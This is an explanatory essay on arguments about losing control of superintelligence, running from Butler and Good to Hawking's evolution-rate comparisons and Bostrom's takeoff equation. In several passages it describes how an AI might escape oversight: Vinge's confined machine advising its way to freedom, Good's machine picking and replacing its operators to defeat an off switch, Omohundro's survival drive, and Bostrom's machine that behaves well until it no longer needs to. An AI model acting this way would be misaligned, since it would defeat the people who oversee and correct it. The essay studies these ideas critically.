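# Hawking, Musk and Bostrom on losing control of superintelligence, and the argument that machines change faster than people can adapt

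## What the warning says and where it came from

In 2014 three men warned, within half a year, that people might fail to control an artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than themselves. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* that summer. Brundage (2015), reviewing it for *Futures*, divided it into three parts after its subtitle, "Paths, Dangers, Strategies": how such a machine might come about, what outcome to expect by default, and what people could do about it. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke publicly of the same danger that year. On 2 December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that a full AI would redesign itself "at an ever increasing rate" while "slow biological evolution" held people back. The BBC's report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, also quoted Musk, who called AI "our biggest existential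 threat", and Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less worried and expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time".

### Terms

Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it cannot draft a contract or diagnose a rash. *Control* means people's continuing ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Speed matters to control even with simple machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a driver with working brakes has still lost control if the car hits a wall before he can press the pedal.

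*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved versions make the next improvements. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine capability caused by recursive self-improvement. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it slow or fast depending on how long it takes, and a faster takeoff leaves people less time to prepare.

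*Darwinian evolution* is change in a population because some inherited variants leave more copies than others. An antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a patient, the few resistant ones multiply, and the next infection resists the drug, though no single bacterium has learned anything. In *Lamarckian inheritance*, named after the French naturalist Lamarck, parents pass on improvements they acquired by learning as well as those they were born with. Human genes do not work this way, so a pianist's daughter still has to learn to play, but a copy of a computer program starts with everything the original has learned. *Cultural adaptation* is change in what people know and do, which they pass on through teaching, writing, tools and institutions rather than genes. For example, people learned to sew coats and could settle cold countries without first evolving fur.

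### The argument in five premises

The three warnings share an argument, which runs as follows:

1. AI can come to exceed people in general ability.
2. It then improves faster, partly by its own work.
3. People cannot improve at a comparable pace.
4. The party that falls behind loses control.
5. Safeguards will not be ready in time.

Premises 2 and 3 compare two rates, so they can establish only that a gap widens. Premise 4 is about the gap itself, and it is less obvious than it looks. Ministers direct scientists who know far more than they do, and a child can switch off a chess program that no grandmaster can beat. For premise 4 to hold, the machine has to be ahead in the particular abilities that let one party stop another, such as planning, persuasion and finding the weak point in a lock. Premise 5 compares how long people have before the machine is out of reach with how long the work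 on safeguards takes. Someone can therefore consistently believe that machines will one day improve much faster than people and still reject the conclusion, because they think that day is far off or that the safeguards will take less time than the pessimists expect.

The three men relied on different premises. Hawking relied on premises 2 and 3, and treated premise 4, that people "couldn't compete", as something that follows from them. Bostrom relied most on premises 2, 4 and 5, since he held that a takeoff might leave no time to correct a machine with the wrong goals, so control has to come first. He relied much less on Hawking's form of premise 3. He discussed ways to raise human intelligence, including embryo selection, and still thought that machines had more room to grow. Musk relied on premise 5, since the urgency of his request for government oversight of AI depends on the fear that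 governments will otherwise act too late. Not all of their critics rejected premise 1. The BBC reported that Carpenter also believed full AI would come in the next few decades.

### Samuel Butler, 1863

None of the five premises was new in 2014, and the comparison that made Hawking's warning famous was 151 years old. Samuel Butler, later a novelist, spent four years in New Zealand and obtained Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived, according to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution. On 13 June 1863 the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which he signed "Cellarius". Butler asked readers to consider the lever, the wedge and the pulley, and then the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. He wrote that machines had advanced with "gigantic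 strides" compared with the "slow progress of the animal and vegetable kingdom". He concluded that people were creating their own successors and would find themselves, "in the course of ages", the "inferior race".

So Butler already had premise 3 in nearly the form Hawking gave it, with biology changing more slowly than machines. He had premise 2 only in part, because his machines did not redesign themselves. He proposed that usefulness to man had shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. People keep and develop the useful designs, and the others die out, as he thought clocks might one day give way to watches. He noticed that machinery already helped to make machinery, but he thought machines would depend on people to reproduce them until they had developed organs of their own, which he could hardly imagine.

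Butler's tone is half joking (he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines"), and his ending is wilder than anything Hawking or Musk said. He first supposed that the machines would treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because the machines would need them. Then he called for the destruction of every machine. He added that anyone who objected that this was impossible was proving that the servitude had already begun. This is a rather good early version of premise 5, that people may depend on a technology so much that they lose the power to stop it, well before it outwits them.

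Butler's comparison has a problem that also affects Hawking's. If human preference selects the machines, then people made the gigantic strides. The progress from the lever to the steamship shows how fast people can change what they know and do while their genes hardly change. Butler himself came to something like this view two years later, in a second letter to The Press, where he treated machines as extensions of the human body that increase people's physical and mental powers and alter the surroundings in which they grow up. He returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), through which the idea reached Alan Turing.

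### Turing and Good

In 1951 Turing, the mathematician who had laid the foundations of computer science in the 1930s, gave a talk on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. The talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), described a machine that would learn from experience. It would keep a memory of everything it had been told and every move it had made in its games, with indexes for finding similar past situations. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of the machine's insides would teach it, using one key for pleasure and another for pain. When it had to choose, it would look up what had followed from similar choices before. At first it would weigh conflicting indications by a crude rule, such as a majority vote. Turing supposed that, very late in its education, the machine would investigate this rule and perhaps find a better one.

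That last step is a small piece of self-improvement. Turing concluded that once the method had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect "the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. He thought machines would pull ahead because they would not die and because they could talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". Both reasons concern the accumulation of learning rather than genes. Death interrupts that accumulation in people, and teaching only partly repairs the loss. He thought intellectuals would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the standard the machines set. He gave no figures or date for any of this.

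Turing was also less certain about premise 4 than the famous sentence suggests. In another remark from 1951, which Wilks (2019) quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, he considered that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments". He said that even then, people should feel "greatly humbled" as a species.

Turing was vague about how machines would speed up. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about the danger of AI, found a precursor in lectures that the mathematician John von Neumann gave in 1949. Von Neumann argued that a machine below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than itself. Above that level, each machine can build a more complex one, and the process can become "explosive". The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking,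 applied the word to intelligence in 1959. He wrote that an "explosion" will follow once a good enough machine is put to work designing a better one.

The classic statement came six years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers credited Good's article with the basic argument that later writers have used.

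The first inference is sound because it follows from the definition, but the word "unquestionably" is too strong. If the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, the next gain might be only 5 per cent because the easy improvements have gone. If every later gain is half the one before, the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21 per cent better than the first. If each successor is instead 10 per cent better than the machine before it, the eighth is more than twice as good as the first machine, and the improvement has no limit. Good's definition allows both cases. Which one occurs depends on whether improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them. That is a factual question about research, and premise 2 depends on it too.

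Readers who know Good only for the explosion may be surprised that he began by claiming that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did. Vinge (1993) quotes him in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This is an odd safeguard, because it depends on the machine's help to control it and so works only if the machine is already well disposed.

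Good seems to have worried about this more as time went on. In 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprinted, he explained why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend its own operators and good pay for them, choose older men who did not fear losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they do with politicians. He proposed an association to study the matter and hoped that by 1980 people would have "thoroughly discussed" the safeguards. Premises 4 and 5 both appear here, 44 years before Bostrom's book, with 1980 as the deadline for premise 5.

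### Vinge, 1993

Vernor Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. At a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he predicted that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would bring "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control", which he called the Singularity. Like Butler, he argued by comparing rates, but he used three. Animals adapt and invent, often no faster than natural selection allows. People can try out possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems "thousands of times faster than natural selection". Machines would run the same kind of trial much faster still, and Vinge expected the jump from people to machines to be as radical as the jump from animals to people.

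This is a better argument than Butler's because it recognizes that people adapt much faster than their genes evolve. It also needs more evidence. It is easy to show that machines change faster than biological evolution, since even bicycles do. Showing that they will outpace human thought, aided by books, laboratories and computers, requires knowing how fast the machines would improve. Vinge argued largely from the steady growth of computer hardware, but he cautioned that speed alone might not amount to much. A dog's mind run at very high speed might live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching a single human insight.

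He was gloomier than Good about safeguards. Against the proposal to confine the machine and only read its answers, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds on their clock. He had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. He also doubted that rules built into the machine's mind would work, because strict rules would make it less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. He applied the same reasoning to governments, arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. This argument from competition applies even without superintelligence.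 The argument against confinement assumes an enormous difference in speed, but does not show that it would arise overnight.

Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added that if engineers could not automate increasingly complex design work, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and runaway growth in intelligence would never happen.

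Vinge allowed one exception to premise 3. Computer networks and better interfaces between people and machines might raise human intelligence along with machine intelligence, and he thought this was probably an easier way to reach superhuman ability than AI alone. His examples, such as teams of people and computers at chess tournaments, were modest, but they count as cultural adaptation and mean that the human pace is not fixed. In the BBC interview, Hawking gave biological evolution as the human limit, which was Butler's comparison from 1863 rather than Vinge's.

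## Hawking's argument from slow biological evolution

Eighteen years before the BBC interview, Hawking gave a fuller account of human evolution in a public lecture, *Life in the Universe* (Hawking, 1996). He divided the history of life on Earth into phases according to how information passes from one generation to the next. For about three and a half billion years, it passed through DNA, and natural selection among random mutations improved it. In about the last ten thousand years, people have also passed information on outside their bodies, above all in writing. Hawking called this the "external transmission phase". He expected it to be short, because he thought people or machines would soon begin to redesign themselves.

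### The arithmetic of genes and books

Hawking compared DNA with books by counting bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so twenty bits are enough to pick out one item from about a million. Bits measure how many possibilities a message rules out, not whether the message is true or worth having. A page of letters typed at random takes at least as many bits to record as a page of Darwin's writing.

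Human DNA is a string of about three billion chemical letters of four kinds. Identifying each letter takes two yes-or-no answers, or two bits, so the whole string holds about six billion bits. (The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *Response to Stephen Hawking*, put it at 800 million bytes, which is nearly the same.) Hawking judged that much of the string is redundant or inactive, and he estimated the useful part at a hundred million bits, less than 2 per cent of the total. A paperback novel holds perhaps two million bits, so the useful DNA holds about as much information as fifty novels. A national library of five million books holds ten trillion bits, a hundred thousand times as much as the useful DNA.

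The rates of change matter more for his argument. People took several million years to evolve from apes, and Hawking supposed that the useful information in their DNA changed by only a few million bits in that time, or about one bit a year. By contrast, publishers were bringing out some 50,000 new books in English every year, which contained a hundred billion bits at two million bits each.

Hawking said that most of the new text is "garbage", so he concluded that useful information accumulates "millions, if not billions" of times faster in books than in DNA, rather than a hundred billion times faster. If the ratio is a billion, one bit in a hundred is useful, or about two pages of a 200-page novel. If it is a million, only one bit in 100,000 is useful, which leaves twenty bits per book, or two or three letters. Even if the average new book added that little, the written record would still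 change a million times faster than the genes.

Few of the bits in the books are useful. Some are predictable, such as the "u" after a "q". Many repeat what other books contain, since romances share most of their plots and a new chemistry textbook mostly restates older ones. Others record mistakes, or facts that nobody will ever use. The few million bits counted for DNA are what remains after natural selection has removed most of the harmful changes, so a fair comparison has to discount the books heavily. Hawking made this correction for the rates but not for the totals. His ratio of a hundred thousand compares the entire text of the library with only the useful part of the DNA. If all of the DNA is counted, the ratio falls to about 1,700.

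All these figures are rough, and Hawking did not explain where the few million bits came from. But his conclusion about the rates can hold even with a large error. If human DNA had changed a thousand times faster than he supposed, the information in books would still grow at least a thousand times faster than the information in DNA.

Hawking recognised, however, that a growing library does not by itself make its readers more capable. He said that someone who read a book a day would need about 15,000 years to get through a national library (for five million books, the figure is nearer 13,700). On his figures, publishers would add about 137 books in English for every one the reader finished. The brains that have to process this information "have evolved only on the Darwinian time scale", over hundreds of thousands of years. People cope by specialising in increasingly narrow fields, which he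 expected to become a major limitation.

### Self-designed evolution

Hawking's 1996 complaint about slow evolution was about human aggression and had little to do with AI. Instincts that had helped people survive in caves could now destroy everyone in a nuclear war, and he thought there was no time to wait for natural selection to make people cleverer and kinder. People would have to do it themselves by changing their own DNA, which he called "self designed evolution".

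Hawking expected the genetic engineering of humans to start with repairing disorders caused by single genes, such as cystic fibrosis. Intelligence probably depends on a large number of genes, which are much harder to find and disentangle, but he was sure that people would learn to modify both intelligence and aggression within the next century. He also expected laws against engineering humans, and that some people would break them. Unimproved humans "won't be able to compete" with the improved ones, he said, and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". The new race would go on improving itself "at an ever-increasing rate".

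Hawking used almost the same words about AI in 2014. The underlying argument is that a group that can redesign itself will leave behind one that cannot, whether the first group is human or machine. The 1996 lecture discussed machines mainly as space probes that would mine distant planets for material to build more probes. Hawking regarded such machines as a new form of life that could eventually replace life based on DNA. He thought they could design themselves too, and left open whether the next phase of evolution would be biological or mechanical.

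Hawking returned to the subject at the White House in March 1998, in his lecture *Science in the Next Millennium*. He complained that nearly every vision of the future since H. G. Wells had shown a static society. He forecast genetic engineering and "self-designing computers with artificial intelligence", according to a summary of the lecture quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1998). The Independent reported that he thought computers at the time had "speed but no intelligence". He said he was only predicting that someone would design an improved human, not judging whether they should.

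By 2001 Hawking was recommending what he had earlier predicted. He told the German magazine *Focus* that people should pursue genetic modification "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones", in The Independent's translation. According to IT World Canada, he also wanted engineers to connect the human brain directly to a computer, so that the artificial brain would add to human intelligence rather than oppose it.

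Kurzweil answered that genetic engineering could never keep biological intelligence in the lead. He claimed that electronics was already 100 million times faster than the brain's electrochemical circuits, and that any brain built from DNA would be slower than a machine, however well people designed it. If he was right, premise 3 (that people cannot improve at a comparable pace) is stronger, because even deliberate changes to human biology would not let people keep up. His objection is weaker against the brain–computer link, because electronics would do part of the thinking.

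### The May 2014 article

Hawking's most careful public case for taking superintelligence seriously did not mention slow evolution. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) published it in The Independent on 1 May, while the film *Transcendence*, about a superhuman machine, was in cinemas. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, who had co-written a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek.

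They began by noting that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than those in a human brain. They then cited Good's argument for an intelligence explosion and concluded that "an explosive transition is possible". Such machines might outwit financial markets, invent faster than human researchers, manipulate political leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it, but in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

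In the article, the four scientists said that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that success in creating it would be the biggest event in human history. But they complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was studying the risks, and compared this neglect to dismissing a message from approaching aliens.

The physical argument shows that premise 1 (that AI can exceed people in general ability) could be true, but not when that might happen. Good's argument has the gap discussed above, since improvements may get harder to find. But the four scientists did not need to explain what limits the human pace. If machine ability grew explosively, it would overtake human ability whether people improved through genes, books or anything else. This makes their article harder to challenge than the interviews that followed it.

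### Eighteen years against eighteen months

Hawking gave his best-known warning when the BBC asked him about his new communication system. Intel had built the system, which used software from the British company SwiftKey to learn how he wrote and suggest his next word. Hawking said that such primitive forms of AI had been very useful, but that full AI could end the human race. In the fuller wording that Rappler printed, he introduced the warning with "I think".

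Hawking gave the BBC no figures for "slow biological evolution", but he gave some to the Financial Times for *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He said genetic engineering could improve the human race, but people would not see any benefit for about 18 years. Computers, according to Moore's Law, double their speed and memory every 18 months. He had used both figures in the *Focus* interview thirteen years earlier, where the 18 years stood for one human generation. If scientists alter an embryo's genes to try to make a cleverer person, they have to wait until the child grows up to know whether it worked.

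Eighteen years is 216 months, enough time for 12 doublings, so computers would have 4,096 (2^12) times the speed and memory by the time the first improved children grew up. If scientists then used what they had learned to design a second generation, those children would reach adulthood alongside computers almost 17 million times as powerful as the originals.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two figures measure different things. The 18 months is the time needed to achieve an improvement of a known size, while the 18 years is the time needed to find out whether an improvement, whatever its size, has worked. The computers' gain is also in speed and memory, and making a pocket calculator 4,096 times faster would not give it the ability to plan. Hawking himself had pointed out in 1998 that speed and memory are not the same as intelligence.

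The doubling rate has not held up either. Moore's Law is an observation about the chip industry, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, who forecast in 1975 that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. Eighteen months later became a popular estimate of how long overall computer performance takes to double. Clock speeds of ordinary processors had largely stopped rising by the mid-2000s, well before Hawking spoke to the Financial Times, because faster chips ran too hot. Manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said the company's doubling time had lengthened to about two and a half years.

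Over 18 years, doubling every two years gives nine doublings, or a factor of 512, while doubling every two and a half years gives a factor of about 150. Genetic engineering would still be far behind, so the slowdown weakens Hawking's figure much more than his conclusion. The slowdown also matters less for AI than it might seem, because developers now train their largest models on many thousands of chips at once and can get more computing power by buying more chips as well as by waiting for faster ones.

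### Are people more than their genes?

A more serious difficulty is that Hawking's 2014 warning conflicts with his own 1996 lecture. In that lecture he rejected the view that human evolution means genetic change alone, which he thought too narrow. "We are more than just our genes," he said. People may be born no cleverer than their cave-dwelling ancestors, but they have ten thousand years of accumulated knowledge, much of it from the last three hundred. By this standard, people are not "limited by slow biological evolution". Their genes may change by one bit of information a year, but Hawking estimated that their written knowledge grows at least a million times faster.

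Hawking's own life illustrates how technology can extend a person's abilities without changing their DNA. After he died in March 2018, Quartz observed that he could not have lived as he did without the rapid transmission of information he had described in the lecture. The Financial Times reported that the new equipment he was demonstrating in December 2014 let him speak and write twice as fast as before.

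The best defence of the warning comes from the same lecture. The library grows quickly, but on this interpretation biology limits how much of it people can take in, because human brains have hardly changed in ten thousand years. An AI system could have a larger memory, read everything and then redesign the part of itself that does the reading. Hawking may well have had this in mind, though he did not say so explicitly in either interview.

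The defence strengthens the argument but makes it depend on something Hawking did not show. Human ability can grow even if the brain stays the same. Thousands of specialists can divide the library between them and use computers for work that would overwhelm any one person. The argument then depends on how far these arrangements can be extended before human brains limit them. Hawking was fairly pessimistic about this, saying in 1996 that knowledge could not keep growing exponentially for long at the rate of the previous three centuries.

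He could have avoided the difficulty by using another number from the lecture, his estimate that the timescale on which people accumulate information had shrunk from hundreds or thousands of years to "about 50 years, or less". He did not define this timescale exactly, but in 50 years computing power would double 33 times at one doubling every 18 months, or 25 times at one every two years. Even 25 doublings would multiply it by more than 30 million. So he could have counted books as part of human evolution and still argued that people were too slow. Critics would then have had to argue about how fast human knowledge grows and whether more computing power means more intelligence, which are better questions than whether genes change slowly.

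### Competence rather than malice

In January 2015, Hawking, Musk and Bostrom signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Galef (2015) announced it on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. Hawking and Musk were scientific advisers to the institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. The signatories called for research on making AI systems beneficial as well as more capable, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document listed possible research topics.

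The institute eventually counted 11,251 signatures, including those of Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who then ran Facebook's AI laboratory. So many people could sign partly because signing committed them to so little. The letter did not mention human extinction, slow evolution or an intelligence explosion, and even a researcher who expected superintelligence in 500 years could agree with it. The signatures are therefore poor evidence that AI researchers agreed with Hawking's warning, but better evidence that many of them thought work on safeguards should begin. That matters for premise 5 (that safeguards will not be ready in time).

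Hawking explained his view in more detail that October, when he answered questions that Reddit users had been posting since 27 July, according to Hawking and r/Science AMAs (2023), in *Science AMA Series*. His answers on AI appear in full in Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher of AI complained that the press presented Hawking and Musk as believers in "evil AI". Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people and replied, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project may have nothing against ants but will still flood an anthill that is in the way. Hawking said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals did not match their own.

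A biologist raised a sharper objection by asking why AI systems would want to take over anything. Species compete, the biologist argued, because billions of years of selection have favoured those that reproduce most, but AI systems have not gone through this selection. Hawking accepted this and said that an AI that people design can in principle have any goals. But he cited an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a very intelligent system would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve its other goals. For example, a machine whose only goal is to prove theorems can prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switches it off. People could then lose resources they need to such a machine, even though it had not evolved to compete.

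This is a considerable improvement on the BBC interview, in which Hawking took premise 4 (that the party that falls behind loses control) for granted. The Reddit answers give a reason for it that does not depend on how fast people evolve. The ants would be no safer if they evolved ten times faster. The danger comes from the machine being far more capable than people and having goals that conflict with theirs. Hawking's "probably" was appropriate, because Omohundro's argument shows that survival would be useful to a machine with almost any goal, but engineers might still find a way to build one that lets people switch it off.

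Hawking wrote that researchers did not agree on how long human-level AI would take, and that people should not trust anyone who was certain that it would or would not arrive in their lifetime. He thought the important threshold was the point at which an AI became better than people at designing AI. After that, an intelligence explosion might produce machines that exceed human intelligence by more than human intelligence exceeds that of snails. Making AI beneficial might take decades of research, so he wanted that research to start at once and not "the night before the first strong AI is switched on". This argument is sensible given the uncertainty about dates, and someone can accept it without believing that superintelligence is close.

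### The last interview and the last book

Hawking was blunter in a 2017 interview with *Wired*, saying, "I fear that AI may replace humans altogether" (quoted in Galeon, 2017). According to Fortune's (2017) summary, he feared this because AI would become able to improve and replicate itself, and would then be a new form of life that outperforms humans. This was his 1996 idea about self-reproducing space probes, except that the replacement would happen on Earth.

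Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after he died. In the chapter *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* he argued that an earthworm's brain works in much the same way as a computer, and that evolution implies there is no difference in kind between an earthworm's brain and a human one. If so, computers can in principle match or exceed human intelligence. The first step is the doubtful one, because he stated it as his opinion without giving evidence. Even if he was right, the argument only shows that such a computer is possible.

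Hawking used Moore's Law again to estimate a date. If computers kept doubling in speed and memory every 18 months, he thought they would probably overtake people within the next hundred years. A century at that rate contains 66 doublings, which multiply computing power by nearly a hundred billion billion, so almost any estimate of the computing power needed for human intelligence would give the same answer. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether chips can keep improving for a century and whether computing power is what AI lacks.

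The same chapter repeats the BBC warning about slow biological evolution almost word for word. Hawking then mentioned the more hopeful view that people would stay in command of technology "for a decently long time", the phrase Rollo Carpenter had used to the BBC in 2014, and said he was "not so sure". Elsewhere in the book he reused much of the 1996 lecture. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quoted his renewed claim that there was "no time to wait for Darwinian evolution", along with his prediction that people would defy the law to create superhumans. He corrected his 1996 statement that human DNA had not detectably changed in ten thousand years, now accepting that it had changed somewhat. He still described people as limited by their genes in one chapter and as more than their genes in another, without reconciling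 the two.

He continued to hope that people could improve their own abilities, and he now expected more from electronics than he had in 1996. He believed brain–computer interfaces were the future of communication. He wrote that using electrodes on the skull was like looking through frosted glass, while implants would work better but risked infection. He did not claim that such devices would keep people ahead of AI, and he emphasized preparation more. When people invented fire, he wrote, they "messed up repeatedly" and then invented the fire extinguisher. With nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and strong AI, he thought people should aim to get things right the first time, because they might not get a second chance.

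## Bostrom's argument that control must come before superintelligence

Hawking feared that people might not get a second chance with strong AI, and Bostrom tries to explain why in *Superintelligence*. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl as their servant. One sparrow suggests working out how to tame an owl first, but the others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough. Bostrom dedicated the book to the sparrow who objected.

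The argument behind the fable is that a machine could become far more capable than people, possibly within days, and the first to do so might be too powerful for anyone to stop. Its goals could be almost anything, but whatever they were, it would have reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and it might behave well only until it no longer needed to. If this is right, people have to know how to control a superintelligence before they build one. Bostrom did not claim that disaster was certain. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives his conclusion as the claim that existential catastrophe is a "plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion.

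### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom described three ways in which a machine could be more intelligent than people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, as in a company or a scientific field, but far more effectively than either. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people could not do in practice even with unlimited time, just as a chimpanzee with unlimited time would not learn algebra.

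*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary from an online reading group on the book, shows how adding speed differs from adding people. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. Bostrom thought that any of the three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so the differences matter most at the start.

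Bostrom's most concrete evidence that machines have room to improve is a comparison of hardware, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints from his book. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second (2 GHz), ten million times faster. Nerve signals travel at most 120 metres a second, while light travels 300 million metres a second, 2.5 million times faster. Signal speed limits how large a brain can usefully be. If any two parts have to exchange a message and a reply within a hundredth of a second, they can be at most 60 centimetres apart using nerves, but 1,500 kilometres apart using light.

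These ratios do not mean that a machine would think ten million times faster than a person, because a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at once. If each fired 200 times a second, together they would fire about 20 trillion times a second, ten thousand times the number of cycles a 2 GHz processor completes. A firing and a cycle also do different amounts of work. The machine's clear advantage is in long chains of steps that have to happen in order, since a brain can complete only about a hundred such steps a second. Bostrom acknowledged that brains still compared favourably with computers in total computing power. He gave more weight to engineers' ability to keep improving computers and adding more of them, whereas the skull limits the size of a brain.

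Software advantages may matter more. Engineers can change part of a program and see what happens, which is much harder with a living brain. They can also copy a trained program as often as their hardware allows. Copies that share a goal do not need managers to stop them from working against each other. Bostrom imagined a billion copies pooling everything they had learned in the previous hour, though he noted this would require a common format for memories.

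Bostrom's case for premise 3 (that people cannot improve at a comparable pace) does not depend on how slowly human genes change, so it avoids the problem with Hawking's, which left out books and institutions. But it shows only that machines' abilities have a higher limit than people's, and gives little indication of how soon machines will approach that limit.

### How long a takeoff would last

Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. A slow takeoff gives governments time to pass laws, see how they work and amend them. A moderate one leaves time for some response, but not enough to be confident that it will succeed. In a fast takeoff, Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost." The outcome then depends on preparations already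 made.

To estimate which is most likely, he used a simple equation:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. *Recalcitrance* is how much effort each further gain takes. If a laboratory doubles its effort while the remaining problems become twice as hard, the system improves at the same rate as before.

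The equation is true by definition, because recalcitrance is the effort divided by the improvement it produces. Bostrom also gave no unit for intelligence. The equation therefore cannot predict anything by itself, and his argument depends on his claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance was high, or would become high, for most ways of improving people. Returns from better diet and public health diminish quickly. Genetic selection may get easier as methods improve, but each generation still has to grow up. People already put enormous effort into improving organisations, and the world as a whole becomes only a couple of per cent more productive each year.

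AI might be different. One missing insight could be holding back a system that is otherwise ready. A machine that learned to read well could take in much of what people have written in a short time, and its owners could make it much larger by buying more computers. Bostrom also expected effort to rise, first because success would attract money and talent, and then because the system would begin helping to improve itself. He called the point at which the system does most of this work the *crossover*. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

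The crossover is further away than it might seem. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same reading group, illustrates this with Google, whose engineers use their own search engine. If they spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching and make the engine 10 per cent faster, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast. A tool has to do a large share of the work on its successor before the feedback speeds up progress much.

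### Three versions of the equation

A worked example shows how much depends on recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system. Let I be the system's intelligence, starting at 1, and suppose the system is past the crossover, so the effort going into improving it is proportional to I. The constant k is 0.1 a year, so in every case the system starts by improving at 10 per cent a year. The cases differ only in their assumption about recalcitrance.

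| Growth law | How difficulty changes when I doubles | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dI/dt = k/I | It quadruples | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.73 |
| dI/dt = kI | It stays the same | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| dI/dt = kI² | It halves | 2.00 | 10.00 | No finite value |

If difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially as I = e^(kt) and reaches 2.7 times its starting level after ten years. If difficulty quadruples with every doubling of intelligence, I = √(1 + 2kt). Growth keeps slowing, and I is 1.7 after ten years and only about 4.6 after a century. If difficulty halves with every doubling, I = 1/(1 − kt). Intelligence then takes five years to double, reaches 10 times its starting level at year nine and 100 times about eleven months later, and the formula diverges at year ten.

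Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the last formula must fail at some point before year ten, because chips, electricity or experiments would run short. But Bostrom's argument requires only a rise too quick for people to respond to. Exponential growth can also be slow. A blog post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, points out that a savings account paying 1 per cent interest grows exponentially without ever making its owner suddenly rich.

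The three laws are also harder to tell apart than the table suggests, because difficulty could fall only slightly as the system improves. With dI/dt = kI^1.1, the formula still diverges, but not until year 100. After ten years the system has reached 2.87, compared with 2.72 for exponential growth. Ten years of imperfect measurements could easily fail to distinguish the two, so people who expect an explosion and people who expect steady growth could both feel that the same record supported them.

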